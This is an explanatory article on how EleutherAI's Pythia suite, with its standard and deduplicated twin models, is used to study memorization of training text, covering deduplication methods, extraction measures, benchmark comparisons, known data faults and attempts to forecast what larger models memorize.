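# What controlled model suites with deduplicated and standard twins reveal about memorization

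## Controlled model suites and the measurement of memorization

A controlled model suite is a family of language models that differ in a few known respects, such as size or training text. Its developers also release the training data, the order in which the models trained on it, and copies of the models saved during training. Researchers use these suites to study how training produces a model's behaviour. Much of that work concerns memorization, the tendency of a language model to reproduce passages of its training text word for word. Memorization matters because training text includes private emails and copyrighted work. It is also about the simplest case of the more general problem of finding out how a given piece of training data affected a given model.

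The best-known suite is Pythia, which the research group EleutherAI released in 2023. EleutherAI trained each size of Pythia twice, once on a large text collection called the Pile and once on a copy without near-duplicate documents. The two models of each size, usually called standard and deduplicated, are twins, meaning that they share a training recipe but their training data differ in one intended way.

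### How a language model trains

A language model consists of a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure that uses them to compute probabilities for what comes next in a text. The procedure works on tokens, which are common chunks of text such as short words, word fragments and punctuation marks. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model computes a probability for every possible next token at each position in a text, and the training algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows. If the text is "the cat sat on the mat" and the model gave "mat" a probability of 2%, the algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make "mat" more likely. This objective does not distinguish learning English from memorizing a passage, since both raise the probability of the correct next token.

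The algorithm processes many texts at once, in batches. A Pythia batch holds 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens each, or 2,097,152 tokens. A step is one update of the weights from one batch, and an epoch is one full pass over the training data. An exposure is one instance of a model training on a given text, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at a given step. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but has not been trained to follow instructions or behave as an assistant. All the Pythia models are base models.

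### What a finished model leaves open

Suppose a base model, given the opening of a news article, completes it exactly. The training data may have held two hundred copies of the article, or just one that the model trained on an hour before the run ended. The article may also be so formulaic that a model never trained on it would have written the same thing. The weights are the sum of all the updates and contain no record of which text contributed what. Comparing the model with the same model trained without the article would settle the question, but that second model normally does not exist.

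Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that AI research generally should distinguish why a model gave a certain output to a certain input from why training led to that behaviour. The second question calls for a study of the training process. One of their examples is neurons that respond to a single class of output. Researchers once thought these neurons were a promising way to understand how networks work. Later studies found that the neurons make performance worse, and then that they are left over from early training. The first researchers had observed the neurons correctly in the finished network but misunderstood their role.

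Checkpoints show when a behaviour appeared, while twins provide a version of the missing comparison. The quality of that comparison depends on what else differs between the twins, and in Pythia they differ in more than the duplicates.

### Pythia's design

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes models of eight sizes, with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters and 1, 1.4, 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion (usually written 70M, 1B and so on). The team put comparability ahead of performance and used one batch size for every model, although small models were commonly trained with much smaller ones. Earlier public model families were poorly suited to this kind of controlled study. The paper's figures for the model with the fewest checkpoints in each family are 30 for GPT-Neo, 8 for BLOOM and 2 for OPT.

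The Pile is an 825-gibibyte collection of mostly English text that EleutherAI assembled from 22 sources. The collection includes academic papers, web pages, Project Gutenberg books, YouTube subtitles, computer code and the Enron company's emails, according to the *Pythia-70M* model card, the documentation page for the smallest of the original models. The Pile contains about 334 billion tokens. The deduplicated copy, which EleutherAI made by automatically searching for near-identical documents, contains about 207 billion.

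Every model trained for 143,000 steps, or just under 300 billion tokens. A standard model therefore stopped before the end of its first epoch and never trained on roughly a tenth of the Pile. A deduplicated model ran out of new text near step 98,700 and began a second pass through its data, so despite deduplication it trained on a little under half of its data twice.

For each model, EleutherAI released 154 checkpoints: the random starting weights, ten from early training (steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512), and one every 1,000 steps after that. It also released the data in training order, with a script that rebuilds every batch, so a researcher can read the 1,024 sequences used at any training step.

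The model card describes all the models as trained "on the exact same data, in the exact same order", which is true across sizes within each version but false between the twins. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) demonstrate the difference in order in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*. They took training texts of the deduplicated 6.9B model and tested whether each twin predicted a text better the later it came in the deduplicated order. The deduplicated model showed a clear trend, while its standard twin showed almost none because its training data was in an independent order.

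The deduplicated 70M and 12B models have trained on the same batches by step 50,000, so the data cannot explain a difference between them at that step. Duplicates may explain a difference between the standard and deduplicated 12B models at the same step, but the models may also differ because one trained on the text in question at, say, step 3,000 and the other has yet to reach it.

### The 2023 retraining and known faults

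EleutherAI retrained the whole Pythia suite and replaced the first release on March 31, 2023. For the first release, it had trained three model sizes with batches of 4 million tokens and had used a different learning-rate schedule for the two largest models. The retraining removed both differences and added the early checkpoints, and Biderman and colleagues reran every analysis in the Pythia paper on the new models. The old models remain available as "v0". EleutherAI renamed their checkpoints to match the new models by number of tokens, so for the three sizes with large batches, the v0 checkpoint labelled step 1,000 comes from the 500th update.

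EleutherAI later added two smaller sizes, 14M and 31M, according to a copy of the project's README file that Ecosyste.ms stored in March 2025. It then trained nine more runs of each size up to 410M with different seeds, the random numbers that fix a run's starting weights and data shuffling. All the extra runs use the standard Pile. From 1B upwards, each size has one standard run and one deduplicated run, so there are no repeat runs to show how much two models of that size would differ by chance when comparing twins.

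Users have also found faults, some of them serious for twin comparisons:

- The deduplicated 2.8B model may have trained on the wrong data. For *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, an undated post on a personal website, its author restarted that model from its published starting weights, once on each version of the Pile. The rerun on the standard Pile stayed closer to the published checkpoints in every configuration that allowed the comparison. The same test on the deduplicated 70M model came out the other way, as it should. The author calls the evidence "convincing but not conclusive".
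- The same post reports corrupt files for the standard 2.8B model. In one file format, each checkpoint was a copy of the deduplicated model at the same step, so anyone who compared the twins from those files compared a model with itself. EleutherAI was repairing the files when the post appeared. Results that rest on the 2.8B pair deserve less trust than those from other sizes.
- According to Pythia Paths, an anonymous third-party note, the downloads named 14M and 31M held deduplicated models until late February 2026, although the README listed them as standard. EleutherAI has since moved them to new names, and EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M-deduped* card confirms what that model trained on. Older papers that used the 14M model as a standard one probably used a deduplicated one.
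- The 6.9B and 12B models drew their starting weights by a different method from the smaller ones, again according to Pythia Paths. The 1B model used a different number format during training, after the usual one led to an unrecoverable failure late in the run. Both facts weaken strict comparisons across sizes.
- The README describes documents as separated by an end-of-document marker, but a user, pietrolesci, in *Sequence "packing" logic*, looked at a small sample and found them joined without one. A complaint about missing markers in the deduplicated data was still open in mid-2025 in Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / EleutherAI/pythia issues and pull requests*. If the markers are missing, a sequence can run from a recipe into a court filing with no sign of the join.

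In the 2.8B post, the 70M rerun used the right data and the original software but had still drifted noticeably from the published model after 1,000 steps, less than 1% of the full run. The cosine similarity of the two sets of weights, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, had fallen to 0.93. Rounding is the likely cause, since it varies with how the hardware divides up each batch. Anyone who repeats part of Pythia's training to test the effect of an altered batch should therefore also retrain an unaltered copy on the same machines and compare with that.

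### Other open suites

Pythia's models are small and old by 2026 standards, and other groups have released suites since. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the weights, data, code and intermediate checkpoints of its OLMo models and their successors, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3. Kuditipudi and colleagues could test OLMo models for traces of data order too, because the order of their training data is recoverable. These models are more capable than Pythia but don't have deduplicated and standard twins. The LLM360 project has released checkpoints and data for its models Amber and K2-65B.

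*The Common Pile v0.1* introduces EleutherAI's successor to the Pile, a dataset of 8 terabytes of openly licensed and public-domain text, along with two models called Comma that trained on it for 1 and 2 trillion tokens. Hubble is the suite closest to Pythia in purpose. Its developers released data, checkpoints and pairs of models. In each pair, one model trained on ordinary text and the other on the same text with chosen passages inserted at random.

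### Three measures of memorization

Most Pythia studies test whether a text is extractable. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) takes its definition from earlier work by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, in which a string is k-extractable if it occurs in the training data and the model generates it when given the preceding k tokens. In the Pythia studies, the model receives the first 32 tokens of a training sequence and must produce the next 32 exactly. Generation is greedy, meaning the model outputs its most probable token at every position.

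The Pythia paper describes the number 32 as largely arbitrary, and the test stops at 64 tokens to limit compute. Running a text through a model takes about a third of the compute of training on it, so testing whole sequences at seven checkpoints would have taken more compute than training the models did. The test covers about 3% of the training text, always the start of a sequence, which can fall in the middle of a document.

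A single wrong token makes a text non-extractable, so the same researchers also use a graded measure, the memorization score. With a prompt of M tokens and a continuation of N tokens, S for the true text and G for the generated one, it is

score(M, N) = (1/N) × the number of positions i from 1 to N at which G(M+i) = S(M+i).

One of their invented examples has the prompt "The patient name is":

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
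|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True text | Jane | Doe | and | she | lives | in | the | United | States | . |
| Generated | John | Doe | and | he | lives | in | the | United | Kingdom | . |
| Match | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Seven of ten positions match, so the score is 0.7, although the model got the patient's first name and country wrong. The score can also be low when the model reveals sensitive details. In another example, the model correctly names a defendant and mentions the trial and the tax charge, but the score is 0.3 because slightly different wording shifts the later words out of position. A score of 1 is equivalent to extractability, but intermediate scores do not measure how much sensitive content the model revealed.

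Counterfactual memorization is how much better a model predicts a text than it would have without training on it. Ideally, researchers would train many models with the text and many without it, then take the difference between the two groups' average prediction quality. Doing this for each text in a collection the size of the Pile would take too much computation, so researchers instead estimate how well the model would have predicted the text without training on it, for instance from the order of the training data.

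Two made-up training texts show how much the measures can differ. The first lists the whole numbers in order. Given the first 32 tokens, any competent model continues the count, whether or not it trained on that document. The second is a string of 64 random digits, each a separate token, that occurs a few times in the data. A model that never trained on the string can do no better than assign each digit a probability of 0.1. Suppose training raises this to 0.3 for each of the last 32 digits, but at a few positions some wrong digit gets 0.35. Greedy generation then produces a wrong digit, so the string is not extractable, even though the probability of the true continuation is now 3³² (about 1.9 × 10¹⁵) times as high as before.

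| Text | Extractable | Memorization score | Counterfactual memorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers in order | yes | 1 | near zero |
| Random digits | no | below 1 | large |

Real training data contain plenty of text like the list of numbers. Biderman, Khan and colleagues note that when a model seems to have memorized something from a single exposure, it has often rebuilt a text that follows a template. A count of extractable texts therefore includes both memorized passages and predictable ones. Random strings avoid this problem when a model reproduces them, since no model will produce 32 particular random digits by luck, so it must have trained on them. If a model fails to produce them, training may still have had a large effect that the extraction test cannot detect.

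## What changes when duplicates are removed

EleutherAI trained the deduplicated half of Pythia because earlier work had found that models trained on deduplicated text perform better and memorize less of it. Comparing the twins gave weak evidence that deduplication reduces memorization and no clear evidence that it improves performance, partly because removing duplicates while keeping the length of training fixed changes several things at once.

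### How deduplication works

Exact copies are easy to find, since a computer can reduce each document to a short code and look for repeated codes. Finding near-copies, such as one press release under two headlines, requires a measure of similarity. EleutherAI used MinHash with locality-sensitive hashing to find them.

1. The program cuts each document into short overlapping pieces, for example every run of five words, and treats the document as the set of its pieces. The Jaccard similarity of two documents is the number of pieces they share divided by the number of different pieces in the two together. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common.
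2. A hash function gives every piece a fixed but random-looking number, and the program keeps only the smallest number in each document. Each piece in the combined set is equally likely to have the smallest number of all. The two documents' minima agree only if that piece occurs in both, so the probability of agreement equals the Jaccard similarity.
3. The program repeats this with many hash functions, often a few hundred. Each document then has a signature of that many numbers, and the share of positions where two signatures agree is an estimate of the documents' similarity.
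4. Comparing every pair of signatures would take too long, since 100 million documents form about 5 × 10¹⁵ pairs. The program therefore splits each signature into r bands of b numbers, and two documents become candidates only if they agree on at least one whole band. For documents with similarity S, the probability of this is P = 1 − (1 − S^b)^r.
5. The program keeps one document from each group of matches and deletes the others.

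*Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025), which describes a mathematical training set, uses 20 bands of 13 numbers to target a similarity of 0.8. With those settings the formula gives:

| Similarity of the two documents | Probability of becoming candidates |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2% |
| 0.7 | 18% |
| 0.8 | 68% |
| 0.87 | 97% |
| 0.9 | 99.7% |

The cut-off is gradual, and about a third of the pairs exactly at the target escape.

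EleutherAI set a strict similarity threshold of 0.87. If documents are compared by their runs of five words, each scattered single-word change alters five runs. Two 1,000-word documents that differ by 13 such changes have a similarity of 0.88, and a fourteenth change lowers it to just below 0.87. A copy with 1.4% of its words altered can therefore count as a different document.

The approach is still standard. *FOLD* (2026) calls fuzzy deduplication, the family of methods that includes MinHash, the dominant technique for cleaning text collections. The pipeline in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) removes exact copies, uses MinHash to find candidate near-duplicates, and then checks each candidate pair by edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other.

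Deduplication reduced the Pile from 334 billion tokens to about 207 billion, a loss of 38%. (Biderman and colleagues also give a starting figure of 300 billion, which would make the loss 31%.) The Pile's makers had deliberately repeated some sources to give them more weight, and deduplication removed those repeats too. The deduplicated Pile therefore probably has a different mix of sources as well as fewer copies.

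Deduplicating whole documents also leaves in passages that recur across otherwise different documents. Sermons that quote the same Bible verse, for example, are not near-duplicates, so document-level deduplication keeps them all. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) sorts texts by how often their 32-token continuations occur in the deduplicated Pile, and one class is extractable texts whose continuations occur more than five times. The threshold comes from *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024), whose examples of memorized passages include a Bible verse with a count of 175 and a fragment of an American legal citation with a count of 86.

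### Memorization and benchmark scores of the twins

In the usual extraction test, Biderman and colleagues found that the standard 12B model had memorized 1.62% of its training sequences. The deduplicated models had memorized a slightly smaller share of theirs. The researchers suggest that the deduplicated models' extra half-epoch of training may have offset the benefit of removing duplicates.

Biderman and colleagues concluded that deduplication had "no clear benefit" for performance. They ran eight benchmarks on every model at the end of training and at step 93,000, the last step they measured before the deduplicated models began their second epoch. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on LAMBADA, in which a model must supply the last word of a passage. The prompts contained no worked examples.

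| Size | Standard, step 93,000 | Deduplicated, step 93,000 | Standard, end | Deduplicated, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 21.4 | 23.0 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| 160M | 36.8 | 39.8 | 32.8 | 34.2 |
| 410M | 50.0 | 52.9 | 51.6 | 52.4 |
| 1B | 54.9 | 57.3 | 56.2 | 58.0 |
| 1.4B | 59.2 | 59.8 | 61.6 | 61.9 |
| 2.8B | 63.3 | 63.3 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| 6.9B | 65.7 | 67.0 | 67.3 | 68.9 |
| 12B | 68.4 | 69.7 | 70.5 | 71.0 |

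At the end of training, the deduplicated model scores higher than its standard twin at every size, by 0.9 points on average. At step 93,000 it scores higher at every size except 2.8B, by 1.6 points on average. The 2.8B deduplicated model may have trained on the standard data by mistake. Each score has a standard error of 0.5 to 0.7 points, so only the gaps for 160M, 410M and 1B at step 93,000 are clearly larger than sampling error would explain. The agreement across sizes is harder to attribute to sampling error, but the eight deduplicated models share one data order, so they are not independent tests.

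Deduplication looks most favourable on LAMBADA. At the end of training, the deduplicated models lead at six of the eight sizes on PIQA and ARC-Easy, which test everyday and scientific knowledge, but trail at six on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a blank in a sentence refers to. On WSC, a small test of a similar kind, the standard 12B model scores 54.8% and its deduplicated twin 39.4%, but both scores have standard errors of about five points. "No clear benefit" seems right for the benchmarks as a whole, though there may be a small gain on LAMBADA.

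The second epoch did no visible harm. The deduplicated 70M and 160M models got worse at LAMBADA between step 93,000 and the end, but so did their standard twins, which were not repeating their data. Biderman and colleagues note that other groups had found deduplication helpful, and they suggest two possible reasons for the difference. Deliberately repeating good sources may not do the harm that duplication usually does, or the earlier gains may have come mostly from removing poor-quality duplicated text from other datasets.

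### Earlier evidence from C4

The evidence that deduplication reduces memorization is stronger for C4, a large collection of English web pages. In 2021 Katherine Lee and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters: one on C4, one on C4 without near-duplicate documents, and one on C4 after deleting any 50-token string that occurred more than once. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested all three on texts grouped by how often each occurred in the original C4.

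The model trained on the original data reproduced 3.6% of texts with fewer than 35 repeats, compared with 1.2% for the model trained without repeated strings. This difference is far too large to be sampling error in the choice of texts. Deduplication helped for texts with up to about 100 repeats but not beyond that, and extractability rose again at 408 repeats or more. Carlini and colleagues suspect that any deduplication method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes of text misses some copies. If it misses a fixed share, many copies of a text repeated hundreds of times would remain.

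In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found no significant difference in counterfactual memorization between C4 and its near-deduplicated version. They trained 400 small models for each dataset, each on a random quarter of about two million documents, so that for every document they could compare models trained with it and without it. This was a weak test because deduplication had removed only about 3% of the documents. Many near-copies remained, including placeholder pages from a school-alumni website that differed only in the person's name and school.

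Even thorough deduplication might not lower counterfactual memorization, because the measure is already low for duplicated text. If a document has ten copies and a model trains without one of them, it can still learn the text from the other nine. In a collection of news articles, Zhang and colleagues found that among articles with near-duplicates, counterfactual memorization fell as the number of near-duplicates rose, with a correlation of −0.39. Deleting nine of the ten copies should make the text harder to extract, but it could also raise the counterfactual memorization of the remaining copy, which is now the model's only source. The two C4 results are therefore compatible, and the claim that deduplication reduces memorization applies to extraction.

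### Near-copies that survive

Altered copies of a text can also increase how much a model memorizes it, even when they are too different for the deduplication search to find. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured this effect in *The mosaic memory of large language models*. They generated artificial passages of 100 tokens and tossed a coin for each to decide whether to further train an existing model on it and a set of altered copies. They then tested how well the model's outputs distinguished the included passages from the rest, and worked out how many exact copies would have given the same result.

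When ten of the 100 tokens were replaced, an altered copy contributed 0.60 to 0.65 times as much to memorization as an exact copy in the two models with reported figures, Google's Gemma-2B and EleutherAI's GPT-Neo 1.3B. With half the tokens replaced, a copy still contributed 0.13 to 0.19 times as much across the four models tested. Copies whose replacements preserved the meaning contributed only marginally more than copies with random replacements, so the effect comes mostly from shared wording.

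A MinHash search easily misses copies of this kind. If one word in ten changes at random, only 59% of five-word runs stay intact and the similarity is about 0.42, less than half of Pythia's threshold. Suppose a document has nine such variants in the Pile. Deduplication keeps all ten documents, and if each variant counts as 0.6 of an exact copy, the nine add the equivalent of about five more exact copies. This estimate is rough because the experiments used short passages and models that had already finished pretraining.

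Such near-copies are common. Shilov and colleagues found that in SlimPajama, a public training set already deduplicated at the document level, a sequence with 1,000 exact copies had on average 3,000 more within ten edits and over 20,000 within fifty. *Mosaic Memory* (2024), by the same researchers, reported that almost 30% of duplicated sequences in the Pile had at least one near-copy with four or fewer tokens changed. One duplicated sequence in ten had as many of these near-copies as exact copies, so counting only exact copies can miss half the repetition even in the standard data.

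The deduplicated Pythia models still trained on a good deal of repeated text, though less than the standard models did. Researchers sometimes use them as if repetition were no longer a factor. For example, *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2024) uses them "to avoid the effect of duplicated sentences".

### What the twin comparison measures

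Even if the search had found every copy, the comparison of the twins' overall memorization rates would be hard to interpret. Because every Pythia model trained on the same number of tokens, the deduplicated models made about 1.45 passes through their smaller dataset. Leaving aside the tenth of the Pile that the standard models never reached, the average number of exposures changes like this:

| Copies in the Pile | Exposures, standard | Exposures, deduplicated |
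|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.45 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.45 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.45 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.45 |

Deduplication cut the exposures of a text with ten copies by 86% and raised those of a unique text by 45%. (Counting the unread tenth, the unique text's exposures rise from 0.9 to 1.45, or 61%.) An overall memorization rate therefore combines some texts that the model sees much less often with many others that it sees modestly more often. This rate is useful to a developer who wants to know how deduplicating the data affects memorization when training compute stays the same, but it does not isolate the effect of repetition on the memorization of a given text.

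The rates also have different denominators, because the researchers scored each twin on its own training data. Suppose a dataset has 100 sequences, ten of which are copies of one text, and a model can reproduce that text but none of the other 90. Its memorization rate is 10%. Deduplication leaves 91 sequences. If a model trained on those can also reproduce only that text, its rate is 1 in 91, or about 1.1%. The rate is almost 90% lower, although both models can reproduce the same text.

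This second problem makes deduplication look better than it is, while the extra exposures of unique texts make it look worse. The published difference could be small because deduplication had little effect on the memorization of any text, or because large effects cancelled out. The deduplicated 12B model may be able to recite far fewer distinct texts than its twin, or about as many. The C4 study avoided the changing denominator by testing every model on the same texts.

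The order and packing of the data differ too. Removing documents changes where the training software cuts the text into sequences. The Pythia test covers only the start of each sequence, so the passages tested in one twin mostly fall in the middle of sequences in the other, if they remain in its data at all. The twins were also trained on their shared texts at different times and with different text before them.

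Deduplication also changes the mix of sources, which makes differences in memorization harder to explain. Carlini and colleagues had this problem with OPT, a model family trained on deduplicated data that partly overlapped with the Pile. The 66B OPT model had memorized less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model, which has only 125 million parameters. Without access to OPT's training data, they could not tell whether careful curation or just a shift in the sources was responsible. The Pythia twins are much more alike than OPT and GPT-Neo, and their training data are public, so researchers can at least measure how much the mix changed.

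With so few repeat runs, chance could explain a difference as small as the one in overall memorization rates. Biderman and colleagues considered training each model many times but decided against it, estimating that 25 seeds would cost about $10 million in computing. A later section covers how much results vary between seeds.

### A cleaner comparison

The released data and checkpoints allow a better test than comparing the published rates. A researcher would first choose passages that occur in both versions of the Pile. Searching the training batches for exact and near copies would show how often each twin had trained on each passage by a given step. The researcher would then give both twins the same 32-token prompts. Since few passages are fully extractable, the researcher would also record the probability each model assigns to the true continuation.

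The passages fall into groups by exposure. Those with ten exposures in the standard run and one in the deduplicated run show the effect of repetition. Those with exactly one exposure in each run serve as a control, since any difference there must come from the order, the packing, the mix of sources or chance. Subtracting the second difference from the first gives

effect = (standard₁₀ − deduplicated₁₀) − (standard₁ − deduplicated₁),

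where each term is the average log-probability of the true continuation in that group. Each passage is compared with itself in the other twin, which matters because often-repeated texts differ in kind from rare ones. In another part of the C4 study, Carlini and colleagues found that a model had memorized texts with 138 to 158 repeats more often than texts with 159 to 196. Most of the first group turned out to consist largely of blank space. The subtraction does assume that order and packing affect repeated and unique texts equally, which may be false, and only experiments that assign the number of copies at random remove that worry.

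Such a study should exclude the 2.8B pair. For the 70M, 160M and 410M sizes, the extra standard runs would show whether the deduplicated model's results fall outside the normal variation between runs.

The natural checkpoint for comparing the twins is step 98,000, the last one before the deduplicated models began to repeat their data. By then the deduplicated model has trained on nearly all of its text once, while its standard twin has covered only about 62% of the Pile. The standard model has therefore trained on a text with ten copies about six times, so exposures must be counted from the batches, not from the whole dataset.

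Stopping at step 98,000 means comparing two models that have not finished training. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, falls gradually over a Pythia run to 10% of its peak, and at that step it is still at about 30%. The comparison is fair because both twins are at the same point in the schedule, but the gap between them could grow or shrink as the updates get smaller.

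Testing the final checkpoints instead avoids that problem but makes the second epoch a confound again. Because training ended partway through that epoch, the deduplicated model saw a little over half of its data only once, and a researcher could use the data order to restrict the test to those texts. The model saw each of them at least 44,000 steps before the end of training. The standard twin's last exposure would have to be equally old, or the comparison would mix the effect of repetition with that of forgetting.

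## Predicting memorized text from smaller models and earlier checkpoints

A developer can try to predict what a large model will memorize, using less compute than full training, by training a small model on the same data or stopping the large one early and checking which passages it reproduces. Biderman and colleagues tested both methods on Pythia in 2023, in the paper that introduced the memorization score. If the small or partly trained model reproduces a passage, the full model very probably will too. But the full model may also reproduce passages that the earlier test missed, which are the ones a developer worries about.

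### The forecasting problem

The researchers imagine an engineer who is about to train a model with billions of parameters and can do some trial runs first. The training data include a small set of texts that the model should not memorize, such as customer records. Training takes about 6 × parameters × tokens arithmetic operations, so a 1.4B model needs about 12% of the compute of a 12B model trained on the same data.

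The trial model's result on each sequence counts as a prediction for the full model. Two ratios measure how good the predictions are:

precision = (sequences both models memorized) / (sequences the trial model memorized)

recall = (sequences both models memorized) / (sequences the full model memorized)

A false alarm does little harm, since at worst the engineer abandons a trial model that would have been fine. After a miss, the engineer spends the compute for the full run and ends up with a model that leaks the text. The researchers were therefore willing to accept low precision (more false alarms) in exchange for high recall (fewer misses), but they found high precision and low recall.

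| Trial model | Share of 12B compute | Precision | Recall | Memorized sequences missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.6% | 0.956 | 0.197 | 1.90 million |
| 160M | 1.3% | 0.948 | 0.289 | 1.68 million |
| 410M | 3.4% | 0.940 | 0.401 | 1.42 million |
| 1B | 8% | 0.931 | 0.512 | 1.15 million |
| 1.4B | 12% | 0.926 | 0.554 | 1.05 million |
| 2.8B | 23% | 0.909 | 0.658 | 0.81 million |
| 6.9B | 58% | 0.884 | 0.795 | 0.48 million |

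The last column follows from the standard 12B model's overall memorization rate. That model memorized 1.62% of about 146 million sequences, or 2.4 million, and the 1.4B model failed to reproduce over a million of those.

A negative result from the 1.4B model is still informative. That model reproduces about 1.4 million sequences, and the 12B model memorized 1.05 million (0.73%) of the other 144.6 million. For a text with average properties, a negative result therefore lowers the risk that the 12B model memorized it from 1.62% to 0.73%. An engineer with 1,000 such records should expect the full model to memorize about seven of them instead of sixteen. That is a modest gain for 12% of the compute budget, and it doesn't help someone who needs the full model to memorize none of them.

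Predictions from the 12B model's own checkpoints have a recall of 0.500 after 16% of training, 0.711 after 58% and 0.916 after 86%, with precision above 0.91 throughout. A finished smaller model predicts better for similar compute, with a recall of 0.795 for the 6.9B model against 0.711 for the 12B checkpoint at 58%. The comparison is slightly uneven because the checkpoint tests cover only the first 23 million sequences, which all the checkpoints had trained on. When more than about 1% of the final run's compute is available, Biderman and colleagues recommend the smallest model that can use all of it without training on more tokens than the final run. They also suggest putting the sensitive texts first in the data. This advice assumes that a text's position in training does not affect whether the model memorizes it, an assumption discussed in the next section.

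An error in the analysis code greatly inflated the recall figures for the checkpoints in an earlier draft. The researchers corrected the figures and changed their conclusions, so citations of that draft on the reliability of checkpoints are out of date. The corrected results changed little in two further tests. Every recall figure for the deduplicated models was within 0.023 of the figure for their standard counterparts. When the researchers required twice as many matching tokens, recall fell slightly, to 0.497 for the 1.4B model and 0.775 for the 6.9B model.

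It is hard to know how much better a forecast could be. The 12B model has a recall of 1 as a predictor of itself, but a second 12B model trained with a different seed would probably score lower. If it scored 0.85, the 6.9B model's 0.795 would be close to the best possible. Pythia's extra seeds for the smaller sizes would allow the same check on a small scale. There is some evidence that chance plays a part. Chen and colleagues (2024) followed sequences from the deduplicated 410M model to the 2.8B and then the 12B. Over 90% of the highly memorized sequences stayed highly memorized, but a few dropped to a low score in the larger model.

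### Whether memorization is "emergent"

The title of the 2023 paper calls memorization both emergent and predictable. Researchers usually call an ability emergent when large models do much better than the trend in smaller models would suggest, often when all the smaller models score near zero. Biderman and colleagues extend the word to data that a large model memorizes when the behaviour of smaller models didn't indicate that it would, though they admit that the situation is "not totally analogous".

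The figures in the table don't support the term. Each doubling of the trial model's size from 70M to 6.9B adds roughly 0.08 to 0.11 to recall, with no jump. The number of extractable sequences also rises gradually. For the deduplicated models, *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* reports 0.41 million at 70M, 1.03 million at 1B and 1.87 million at 12B.

Single sequences do change abruptly from non-extractable to extractable, but the test has only those two outcomes. Suppose a model predicts 95% of the tokens correctly in some group of texts, with errors scattered independently. It then gets 32 tokens in a row right 19% of the time, compared with 72% at 99% accuracy. A small improvement per token can therefore look like a sudden gain in memorization. The study did show that individual sequences are hard to forecast, although average memorization is fairly predictable across sizes, as the next section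 explains.

### Recited, reconstructed and recollected text

The forecasting study compared lists of memorized sequences without regard to their content. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, by an overlapping team, sorts the sequences by simple rules:

- Recited text has a continuation that occurs at least six times in the training data. Software licences and website boilerplate are typical.
- Reconstructed text occurs less often but follows a repeating or counting pattern, such as "28-63, 28-64, 28-65".
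- Recollected text is everything else that the model reproduces.

The threshold of six comes from perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Among texts with few copies, the memorized ones have much lower perplexity than the others. The difference is greatest at six copies and almost disappears for heavily duplicated text.

| Size (deduplicated) | Recited | Reconstructed | Recollected | Share recollected |
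|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 362,550 | 30,430 | 18,468 | 4.5% |
| 1B | 878,456 | 49,253 | 105,163 | 10.2% |
| 12B | 1,566,369 | 55,114 | 249,733 | 13.3% |

Recited text makes up the large majority of memorized text at every model size, even though these models were trained on the deduplicated Pile. Reconstructed text less than doubles from 70M to 12B, presumably because even the smallest model can continue a numbered list. Recollected text grows more than thirteenfold, so rare text makes up a disproportionate share of the extra text that large models memorize.

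The paper also reports a sudden rise in reconstruction near the end of the 12B model's training, and the researchers conjecture that the model had learned to generalize more complex templates. This rise appears to be an arithmetic error. The paper prints shares of 4.10% reconstructed and 11.34% recollected for the finished model, but its own counts give 2.9% and 13.3%, nearly the same as the 3.0% and 13.3% at the previous checkpoint.

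To test whether the categories help predict memorization, the researchers used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of a text's features into a probability that the model has memorized it. The features included the number of copies, token frequency, compressibility and perplexity. Separate weights for the three categories gave more accurate predictions than either a single set of weights or three categories chosen by an automatic search. The exception was rare text without a template, the category the researchers consider most relevant to privacy, where precision was low.

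Among rare texts without a template, extra copies make memorization more likely and rare tokens make it less likely. For texts that already have six or more copies, further copies have little effect on whether they are memorized.

An engineer could not use these regressions as they stand to predict memorization before training, because perplexity comes from the trained model. The continuation's perplexity also nearly restates the result, since a model that reproduces a text exactly has ranked the right token first at every position. Token frequencies are available before training. Chen and colleagues found in 2024 that, at the end of the prompt, average token frequency rises by about 100 million occurrences in sequences that the 1B model memorized and falls by about a billion in unmemorized ones. A continuation that opens with an uncommon token is evidently harder to reproduce.

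It is doubtful that recollection is a separate kind of memorization. *Guess or Recall?* (Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier, 2025) studied attention weights, which measure how strongly a model draws on each earlier token, in three Pythia models. It tested 54 ways of sorting sequences into categories by training small image-recognition networks to identify the categories from the attention weights alone. When the categories were recited, reconstructed, recollected and non-memorized text, the worst category had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of only 64.7%. The best scheme scored 89.0% and divided memorized text into just two categories: "guess", where much of the continuation follows from the prompt, and "recall", for the rest. Having fewer categories makes the task easier, but this scheme, with non-memorized text as its third category, still beat every four-category scheme after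 a correction for that.

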